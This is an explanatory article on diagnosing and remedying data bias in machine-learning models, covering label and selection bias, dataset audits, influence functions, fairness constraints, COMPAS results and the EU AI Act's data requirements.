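Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, ask what a perfect model would learn from a set of medical images. Such a model makes no training errors, so any bias it has comes from the data. Each image contains signs of disease, $X_Z$, and signs of the patient's group, $X_A$, such as skin colour or marks left by a particular scanner. By their definition, data are unbiased if the signs of group add nothing to the prediction of the label $Y$ once the model has the signs of disease:

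$$P(Y \mid X_Z, X_A) = P(Y \mid X_Z)$$

This fails if the groups differ in how common the disease is, how it appears in images or how people label it. Jones and colleagues call these differences prevalence, presentation and annotation disparities. Each can be legitimate or a fault:

| Disparity | Legitimate example | Faulty example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics changes how common a disease seems in each racial group |
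| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs | Doctors in one area refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease than doctors elsewhere |
| Annotation | Doctors take age into account when they decide whether a scan shows osteoporosis or a similar disease | Software that labels X-rays from written reports makes more mistakes in one language than in another |

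The data alone cannot show whether a disparity reflects a real difference between groups. Suppose 30% of the images from one group and 10% from another show a disease. The disease may really be three times as common in the first group. Or it may be equally common in both, but ill people in the second group rarely reach a clinic. In that second case, a model trained on these images would underestimate the second group's risk if a hospital used it to screen everyone.

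Jones and colleagues suggest imagining a setting without the suspected injustice and asking whether the difference would remain. Older people would still have Alzheimer's more often, so a model should use age, and hiding it would make predictions worse. Mistakes caused by the language of a report would disappear, so a model should not learn them. Answering the question may require a doctor, someone who knows how the hospital collected its data, and sometimes a medical ethicist.

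Jones and Glocker (2025) argue in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that every dataset has conflicting causal explanations that fit it equally well. Every method of measuring or correcting bias therefore relies on assumptions from outside the data.

### Comparing similar cases

Data can still narrow down the possible causes. Developers usually start by comparing errors between groups, but even the best possible model may be less accurate for one group. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* therefore also proposes reweighting the whole population to have the same mix of features as one group, then comparing the model's error in the reweighted population with its error in that group. Developers can also match the mix of outcomes or model scores.

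For a model that does not use group membership, directly or through other features, the results suggest different explanations:

- If matching the features removes the gap, the groups probably follow the same pattern but have a different mix of easy and hard cases.
- If matching the outcomes removes it, the outcome is probably more common in one group, but ill patients look alike in both.
- If neither removes it, the features probably relate to the recorded outcome differently in each group. Aggregation bias, label bias or a missing feature could all cause this.

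The researchers tried this on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Differences in features explained more of the performance gaps when the model predicted income than when it predicted public health insurance. For insurance, giving the model data on people's race or ethnicity also improved predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that the groups follow different patterns, but it doesn't explain why.

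A poor model can also pass the test. If features predict the outcome in the same way for men and women, any model that ignores sex will have equal error for men and women with the same features. Learning curves can help because they show whether more data would reduce the error. Neither method is reliable if an unknown selection process determined who entered the data.

### How much hidden bias could change a fairness score

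When developers suspect a bias but cannot measure it, they can calculate how much it might matter. Fawkes and colleagues do this for three biases. Proxy bias occurs when the recorded outcome differs from the one of interest, and selection bias occurs when the data leave out part of the relevant population. The third bias occurs when an organisation's other policies change the outcomes it later records.

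A bank may use one model to approve loans and another to set interest rates. If the bank charges group B higher rates, more people in group B may default because their payments are larger. The records would correctly show more defaults in group B, and an approval model trained on those records would reject more applicants from that group. The repayment labels would not show that the bank helped cause the difference.

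To see how common these biases are, Fawkes and colleagues judged well-known fairness datasets against a concrete decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and left out datasets with no such decision. They report that 69% of 14 datasets had proxy bias, 85% had selection bias, 85% had bias from other policies and 61% had all three. However, their appendix lists only 12 datasets with a concrete decision. Of those, 9 (75%) had proxy bias, 11 (92%) had selection bias, 11 (92%) had bias from other policies and 8 (67%) had all three. These figures show how often a bias was judged present, not how large it was. For instance, Fawkes and colleagues count hospital readmission as a proxy for recurring illness, but consider it a fairly reasonable one.

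The method starts with a diagram of what causes what. The user then sets a limit on the bias, such as at most 5% wrong labels. A program searches all the causal models that fit the diagram, the data and the limit, and finds the lowest and highest possible values of the fairness measure. The only data it needs are each person's group, recorded outcome and prediction.

The range can be wide. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 are recorded as ill, and a model misses 20 of them, a false negative rate of 20%. If up to 50 labels are wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 47%. It would be zero if the 20 people the model seemed to miss were actually healthy, and 47% (70 of 150) if the model also missed 50 ill people whom doctors recorded as healthy.

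Fawkes and colleagues tested a model trained on the Adult census data to have equal error rates in both groups. They assumed that up to 5% of the labels could be wrong and up to 5% of people could be missing from the data. In the worst case, the true gap in error rates could be as large as mathematically possible. One reason is that the errors could all fall on a small set of people, such as women above the income threshold, who make up only about 4% of the data.

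Across the benchmark datasets, differences in selection rates were the most robust measure, partly because they do not depend on labels. If a model selects 20% of the people in the data and 5% of the population is missing, the true selection rate must lie between 19% and 24%. Differences in false positive and false negative rates were more fragile, and differences in predictive value (the share of positive or negative predictions that are correct) were generally the most fragile, though the order varied between datasets. Despite the robustness of selection rates as a measure, equal rates may be inappropriate if the groups' true needs differ.

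Extra assumptions can narrow the range, but they may be wrong. For example, one could assume that police caught the same share of reoffenders at every COMPAS rating. The false negative rate calculated from arrests would then be correct, however many reoffenders police missed. But if police were more likely to catch reoffenders with high ratings, the calculated rate would be too low, making COMPAS look more accurate than it is. Fawkes and colleagues therefore advise starting with few assumptions and checking how each additional one changes the result.

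### Screening a dataset before training

Other methods look for warning signs before anyone trains the final model. *Data AUDIT* (2023) takes each recorded attribute of a medical image, such as the patient's sex or the type of camera, and measures how strongly the attribute is related to the label and how easily a model could detect it in the image. A model could use an attribute that scores highly on both as a shortcut. In experiments with hundreds of trained models, the method reliably identified nearly invisible marks that led to biased predictions.

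*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) extends the method to other kinds of data under the name G-AUDIT. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, the attributes G-AUDIT rated as the highest risk in one set of images were image height, image width and year of collection. In a set of health records, the clinical specialty of the person who wrote the record was a greater risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks. An audit limited to protected groups would have missed these attributes.

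The results are hypotheses about what a model might use, and developers still have to decide whether it should. In brain scans, age could score highly on both measures because it is visible in the image and related to Alzheimer's disease. A camera used mainly by a cancer clinic could get the same scores, although the camera doesn't affect whether a patient has cancer.

Ceccon and colleagues propose measures for three conditions that can lead to unfairness. One compares the groups' shares of the dataset, and another tests how well the features reveal group membership. For label bias, they test whether a model is worse at separating positive from negative cases in the disadvantaged group, and they also check pairs with one case from each group. When they planted each problem in existing datasets, the corresponding measure responded to it.

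However, they planted label bias by changing positive labels at random, which makes the labels harder to predict. Biased labels in real data can be easy to predict. The health-cost tool described earlier predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so a measure based on prediction could miss its bias. Poor separation can also occur with correct labels if the features are less informative for one group.

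### Checking what the labels mean

The most direct test for label bias is to compare the labels with an independent measure of what they are meant to represent, as researchers did with patients' health in the health-cost case. This test cannot detect an error that both measures share. For example, if doctors fail to diagnose a disease, it will be missing from both the list of diagnoses and the record of treatment.

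Gulamali and colleagues look for indirect evidence with AEquity, their learning-curve method described earlier, which estimates how many examples a small network needs to learn a group's data. To check a label, they use it to compare Black and White patients whom that label places at high risk. If the label selects similar patients in both groups, the two groups' data should be about equally hard to learn.

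The researchers tried this on the health-cost data, using 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available. When they defined high risk by total cost, one racial group needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. When they used the number of active chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically significant. AEquity therefore favoured the number of conditions, which measures health more directly. But equal difficulty does not prove that a label is right, and even a correct label could produce a large difference if a disease really looks different in the two groups.

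The evidence is less clear for AEquity's other use, distinguishing a group with too few examples from one with more varied cases. In a national health survey, the researchers concluded that varied cases were a problem because the combined data were harder to learn than either group's data. But they report difficulty scores of 7.0 for the combined data, 7.0 for White people's data and 6.6 for Black people's data, so the combined data were no harder to learn than White people's.

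Following AEquity's advice did not always help patients either. For one finding on chest X-rays, the gap between groups narrowed, but AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.63 for White patients and from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients. With a stronger network, following the advice changed AUROC by at most about 0.013 for any finding in either group.

Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that AEquity cannot identify a cause that the data do not record. For example, it may show that one group's X-rays are more varied, but not that people in that group reached hospital at a later stage of disease. It also could not identify G6PD deficiency as the reason blood tests were misleading if no one had tested the patients for the deficiency.

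### Finding individual wrong labels

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, search for the particular training examples that cause mistakes. An influence function estimates how the loss on test example $k$ would change if training example $j$ had slightly more weight:

$$\frac{dL_k}{d\epsilon_j} \approx -\nabla L_k^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L_j$$

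Here $\epsilon_j$ is the extra weight, $\nabla L_j$ is how the loss on example $j$ changes with each of the model's parameters, and $H$ describes how the average loss curves around its minimum. A positive result means more weight on the training example would make the test error worse. The researchers average this score over the test examples the model gets wrong, and treat training examples with high averages as possibly mislabelled.

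They first tested the method on handwritten fours and nines, after relabelling 20% of the nines in the training data as fours. At one threshold, it flagged almost 90% of the mislabelled images and only 0.4% of the others. About 96% of the images it flagged were therefore mislabelled.

The method worked less well on chest X-rays. The researchers took 20% of the images that showed fluid around the lungs and labelled them as showing none. These images tended to have higher influence scores, but many correctly labelled images also scored highly. For one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful training images were ones the researchers had mislabelled. The researchers suggest that this may be partly because they calculated $H$ only for the network's last layer.

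The experiments planted errors in one class, not in one demographic group, so they are only indirect evidence about group bias. The method also needs correct test labels, because it starts from the model's apparent mistakes. If most labels for one kind of patient are wrong, the few correct ones may look like errors.

### From a gap to its likely cause

Developers can run these tests in sequence, preferably checking the labels and the sample early, because most of the later tests rely on them.

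| Question | How to check | What the answer suggests | Is outside knowledge needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the gap larger than chance would produce? | Retrain on resampled data and use a large enough test set | If not, there may be no cause to find, or too little data to tell | No |
| 2. Does the label mean the same thing in each group? | Compare it with an independent measure | If not, label bias is likely | Essential |
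| 3. Who is missing, and did the organisation's own policies affect the outcomes? | Trace how people entered the data and how the organisation treated them | Selection bias, or differences that the organisation helped to create | Essential |
| 4. Does the gap disappear among people with similar features? | Reweight the data | If so, the groups probably have a different mix of cases | Yes, to rule out hidden selection |
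| 5. Would more examples from the group reduce its error? | Plot learning curves | If so, scarcity is part of the problem | No |
| 6. Does a more flexible model, or one for each group, reduce the error? | Train and compare the models | If so, misfit or aggregation bias is likely; if not, useful features may be missing | Yes, to identify missing features |
| 7. Would the difference remain in a fairer setting? | Ask experts and the people affected | If so, it may be legitimate; if not, it is probably a fault | Essential |

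Developers should not stop at the first fault they find, since several may be present at once.

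## Which remedy works for which kind of data bias?

A remedy works if it changes the step that caused the fault. This is why adding women's records helped Suresh and Guttag's heart-attack model but not their hiring model. The table applies the same reasoning to the other faults.

| Fault | Remedy | Where the remedy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of a group | Collect more from that group | The features predict the group's outcomes poorly, or the new examples come from an unusual source |
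| Groups that follow different patterns | Add a feature that explains the difference, or fit separate models | Some groups are too small for a model of their own |
| Features that say little about one group | Record new features | Nobody knows which facts are missing |
| Labels that record the outcome differently in each group | Choose a better label, or measure the outcome again | The new label shares the old one's errors |
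| Outcomes known only for people whom someone let through | Let through a random few of the others | Mistakes are too dangerous to risk |
| Correct data from an unequal world | Change the decision, for example with a different threshold for each group, or use no model | People disagree about what a fair result would be |

Reweighting, which makes some examples count more in the average loss, costs less than collecting more data but adds no information. If each of 50 minority patients counts ten times, the group influences the loss as much as 500 patients would, but the model still has only 50 to learn from.

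A better label can be useful even if it is available for only some people. A hospital that can afford laboratory tests for only 500 randomly chosen patients may not be able to train a model on the results, but it can use them to set a model's decision threshold and compare its errors between groups.

In random exploration, a bank approves some applicants by lottery, so it also sees whether people it would have rejected repay. In the earlier loan example, 90% of approved Bs repaid, but the true rate for all Bs with the same features was 70%. If the bank lends to 100 of these Bs by lottery, about 70 will repay, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61% to 79% for the repayment rate. If the bank earns 1,000 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 4,000 on a default, it will lose about 50,000 dollars on the lottery. A court could not responsibly release dangerous defendants by lottery,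 but a clinic could offer a test to randomly chosen patients whom doctors would not otherwise have tested.

### When a fairness constraint corrects biased labels

Developers who cannot replace biased labels can add a fairness constraint, a condition that the model's decisions must meet. Demographic parity requires the model to select the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to select the same share of the qualified people in each group. Equalized odds adds the requirement that false positive rates be equal across groups.

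Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that an equal opportunity constraint can lead to the rule that best predicts the true outcomes, even when developers check the constraint on the same biased data, as they usually have to.

Suppose 800 As and 200 Bs apply for a job, and half of each group has relevant experience. Of the applicants with experience, 80% are suitable, compared with 20% of the others. The most accurate rule is to hire everyone with experience. But past raters marked a random half of the suitable Bs as unsuitable. The records therefore list only 40 of the 100 experienced Bs as suitable, and a model that minimises errors against these records rejects every B.

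Under equal opportunity, the model could reject every B only if it also rejected every A, including 400 suitable ones. Hiring everyone with experience meets this constraint, because it accepts 80% of the people recorded as suitable in each group (320 of 400 As and 40 of 50 Bs). It also makes fewer recorded errors than any other rule that meets the constraint.

Equalized odds does not work here. Hiring everyone with experience would accept 20% of the As recorded as unsuitable but 40% of the Bs recorded that way, because the raters recorded many suitable Bs as unsuitable. To make these rates equal, the best permitted rule is to hire the experienced Bs, reject about 7% of experienced As at random and hire about 27% of As without experience.

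| | No constraint | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if raters mislabelled half of the suitable Bs | 74% | 80% | 72% |
| Accuracy if the records are right | 79% | 77% | 69% |

The bottom row shows how a constraint can do harm. If the ratings are correct, only 40 of the experienced Bs are suitable, and equal opportunity leads the employer to hire 60 others for a job they cannot do well. The records are the same in both rows, so the employer needs outside evidence about the ratings to know whether the constraint will help.

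### Blum and Stangl's conditions

The theorem assumes that the best rule accepts the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in both, with its errors spread evenly, which implies that the groups have equal base rates. It also assumes that only group B's data are biased, and that whether a suitable member of B is left out of the data or given a wrong label does not depend on that person's features. The model is assumed to have unlimited data and to be able to tell the groups apart.

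Let $r$ be group B's share of the population and $\eta$ the error rate of the best rule. The data include a share $\beta_+$ of suitable Bs and $\beta_-$ of unsuitable ones, and raters mislabel a share $\nu$ of the suitable Bs who remain. Equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_+(1-2\nu) - \eta\beta_-\big] > 0$$

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_- - \eta\beta_+(1-2\nu)\big] > 0$$

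The first condition ensures that rejecting everyone produces more recorded errors than the best rule, and the second does the same for accepting everyone. In the hiring example, the left-hand sides are 0.44 and 0.64. With the other numbers unchanged, the first condition would fail if Bs made up three quarters or more of the applicants, because group A would be too small to outweigh the bad labels. If Bs are at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, both conditions hold unless every suitable B is missing from the data or mislabeled.

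*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proves that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in this setting. It also shows that they remain sufficient when some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others', up to a limit, as long as base rates stay equal.

Requiring demographic parity would also produce the best rule in the hiring example, since half of each group has experience. It can fail when people are missing from the data. In one of Blum and Stangl's examples, half of each group is suitable and the features identify them perfectly, but half of the suitable Bs are missing. Only a third of the remaining Bs are suitable, so a model that accepts the suitable half of group A must also accept half of the remaining Bs, including some unsuitable ones.

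Reweighting can correct either fault alone. In the hiring example, giving triple weight to every B recorded as suitable would be enough. But when both faults occur, they can offset each other in the share recorded as suitable. Suppose a quarter of each group is suitable, including 100 of 400 Bs. Two thirds of the unsuitable Bs are missing from the data, leaving 100, and raters mislabel half of the suitable ones. The records then list 50 of 200 Bs as suitable, which is still a quarter, so reweighting to match group A changes nothing. Half of the suitable Bs still have the wrong label, and with slightly more mislabelling the model would reject every suitable B. Requiring equal opportunity still recovers the best rule here.

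### Which constraints survive which errors

A constraint that holds in the training data may not hold in reality. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, worked out which ones do when a firm accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold for their group:

| Error in the data | Still equal in reality | No longer equal, in general |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in the disadvantaged group have negative labels | Selection rates, true positive rates | False positive rates |
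| Unqualified people in the advantaged group have positive labels | Selection rates, false positive rates | True positive rates |
| Scores are too low for qualified people in the disadvantaged group | False positive rates | Selection rates, true positive rates |
| Scores are too low for everyone in the disadvantaged group | None of these | All of these |

The true positive rate uses only people with positive labels. If raters randomly mislabel some qualified people as unqualified, this rate is still correct, because those who keep their positive labels are typical of all qualified people. The false positive rate is distorted because it uses people with negative labels, who now include the mislabelled ones.

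A fairness constraint that still holds despite errors in the data can still lead to bad decisions. When qualified people in the disadvantaged group are wrongly labeled negative, all three constraints raise the threshold for both groups. Without a constraint, the errors would affect only the disadvantaged group.

Liao and Naghizadeh tested this on US credit scores by understating Black borrowers' chance of repaying. Even when the bias was fairly mild, the most profitable rule without a fairness constraint rejected every Black applicant, while all the constrained rules accepted some. On the Adult dataset and a German credit dataset, models trained on altered labels sometimes predicted the original labels more accurately with a constraint than without one. These tests treat the original records as correct, so they show how constraints handle deliberately added errors but don't measure how many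 errors the original records contain.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

A fairness constraint can never improve a model's best possible score on the data and measure it optimises, because the constraint only removes options. This is why many researchers describe a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. In the hiring example, equal opportunity lowers accuracy against the biased ratings by two percentage points but raises accuracy against the true outcomes by six, a gain that a developer who has only the ratings would not see.

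When the labels are right and the model is already as accurate as possible, a fairness constraint can reduce accuracy, and how much depends on the constraint. Suppose a perfect model assesses 100 people in each of two groups, with 60 qualified in one and 40 in the other. Equal selection rates would require at least 20 mistakes. Equal opportunity would require none, because the model already accepts every qualified person.

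Developers who have decided to equalise error rates between groups seem to do best on tabular data by taking the most accurate model and choosing a separate decision threshold for each group. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared this simple method, applied to racial groups, with five popular fairness methods. They trained about 11,000 models, mostly on Ding and colleagues' five census tasks. For any given remaining gap in error rates, the group thresholds matched or beat the accuracy of every other method tested.

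Earlier comparisons were often unfair to group thresholds. Some compared methods built on different underlying models, and some compared thresholds that made error rates exactly equal with methods that only narrowed the gap. Cruz and Hardt corrected both problems, but they did not test images or text, and they measured errors against the recorded labels. If those labels are biased, as the ratings were, group thresholds could equalise the wrong error rates. The method also requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, and the law may forbid using that information.

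### Fairness and accuracy in COMPAS

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that fairness constraints need not reduce the accuracy that matters in criminal justice, because rearrest is a biased proxy for reoffending. They trained models on COMPAS data with and without constraints. Their published counts, for 1,244 people, imply the following results against rearrest. Each constrained model has its own unconstrained comparison, shown first in each cell:

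| | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Black defendants | 72.6% → 59.4% | 74.6% → 74.2% |
| Accuracy, other defendants | 75.8% → 72.4% | 78.5% → 77.5% |
| Rated high risk but not rearrested, Black defendants | 18% → 1% | 27% → 8% |
| Rated low risk but rearrested, Black defendants | 41% → 95% | 24% → 51% |

The last two rows give shares of the people police did not rearrest and of those they did. The model with demographic parity had nearly equal selection rates because it rated about 98% of people low risk, so it hardly distinguished between them. The model trained for equalized odds lost little accuracy, but its error rates still differed between groups.

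The argument is sound in principle, as the hiring example shows, but these data cannot confirm it because they do not measure true reoffending. Counting crimes that police missed would not make the parity model look better, since it would add to the number of offenders the model rated low risk. The model would look better if many rearrests were wrongful, or if courts cared only about violent crime and most rearrests were for minor offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai raise both possibilities but do not measure how common either is in their data.

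They also say that their results could support ending automated risk assessment in criminal justice. It is reasonable not to deploy a model when errors are serious, nobody can measure the true outcome, and different plausible assumptions about the labels lead to opposite rules. But someone still has to make the decision, and a judge who relies on the same arrest records may repeat their bias.

### Balancing the wrong groups

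The group with worse predictions is not always the right group to use in the remedy. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex did not help. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and heart-monitor wires as signs of disease, and that these appeared at different rates in men's and women's images. When researchers balanced the test images for these objects, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

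Alloula and colleagues built similar problems into four datasets of images and text. In their chest X-rays, having a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of training images for one sex and 80% for the other, but was unrelated to it in the test images. If the training data is balanced by sex, pacemakers still match the diagnosis in 87.5% of images, so the model can still use them as a shortcut. Giving equal weight to every combination of pacemaker status and diagnosis makes pacemakers much less useful for predicting the diagnosis.

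The study tested four methods on each dataset. Using the groups that corresponded to sex made overall performance worse in 10 of 16 experiments and had no effect in four. Without a remedy, average accuracy in whichever of those groups fared worse was 70.5%. With two reweighting methods, it was 69.4% when the methods used those groups and 77.9% when they used combinations of the shortcut and the label. The study covers only misleading correlations, so it does not show which groups to use when the problem is scarce data or biased labels.

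Another approach, fair representation learning, tries to remove all information about group membership from the model's internal representation of each case. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that when new cases resemble the training data, this either makes an ideally trained model less accurate or changes nothing. For example, if signs of age in brain scans help a model predict Alzheimer's disease, removing them makes it less accurate. If they do not help, an ideally trained model would already ignore them. The method might help if the link between group and label is a fault in the training data that will be absent when the model is used.

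### Reported success in health care

*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. Thirty reported that their remedy reduced bias, three that it was ineffective, and two reported no observable effect.

This success rate is weak evidence about what would help patients. Each study used its own definition of success, none tested its remedy in real clinical care, and researchers may be less likely to publish failures. The review's classification is also questionable, because it counts Obermeyer and colleagues' study as one of the two with no observable effect, although changing the label in that study greatly reduced the bias.

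### Documenting data for uses nobody planned

People who collect a dataset cannot foresee every task that others will use it for, so they cannot remove every bias in advance. But they can record what later users need to know to judge the dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a proposal by Gebru and colleagues, lists questions for them to answer, including why they created the dataset, how they collected and labelled it, and which tasks it is unsuitable for.

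For example, a note on the hospital bills discussed earlier could state that anyone looking for the sickest patients should use another label. Keeping the original measurements also helps, because later users who have exact incomes instead of a yes-or-no label at 50,000 dollars can choose a threshold that suits their task. However, nobody can document a fault that has gone unnoticed, such as undiagnosed G6PD deficiency.

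The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of this for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 10, as adopted in 2024, training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors "in view of the intended purpose". The same records could therefore meet the standard for one purpose but not another. Developers must state what they assume the data measure, look for biases likely to cause discrimination or harm, and identify gaps. They must also consider the place and setting in which people will use the system.

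The original Act applied these duties from August 2, 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from August 2, 2027 to those that are part of certain regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Developers can find the date that applies to them in the Act's current text.
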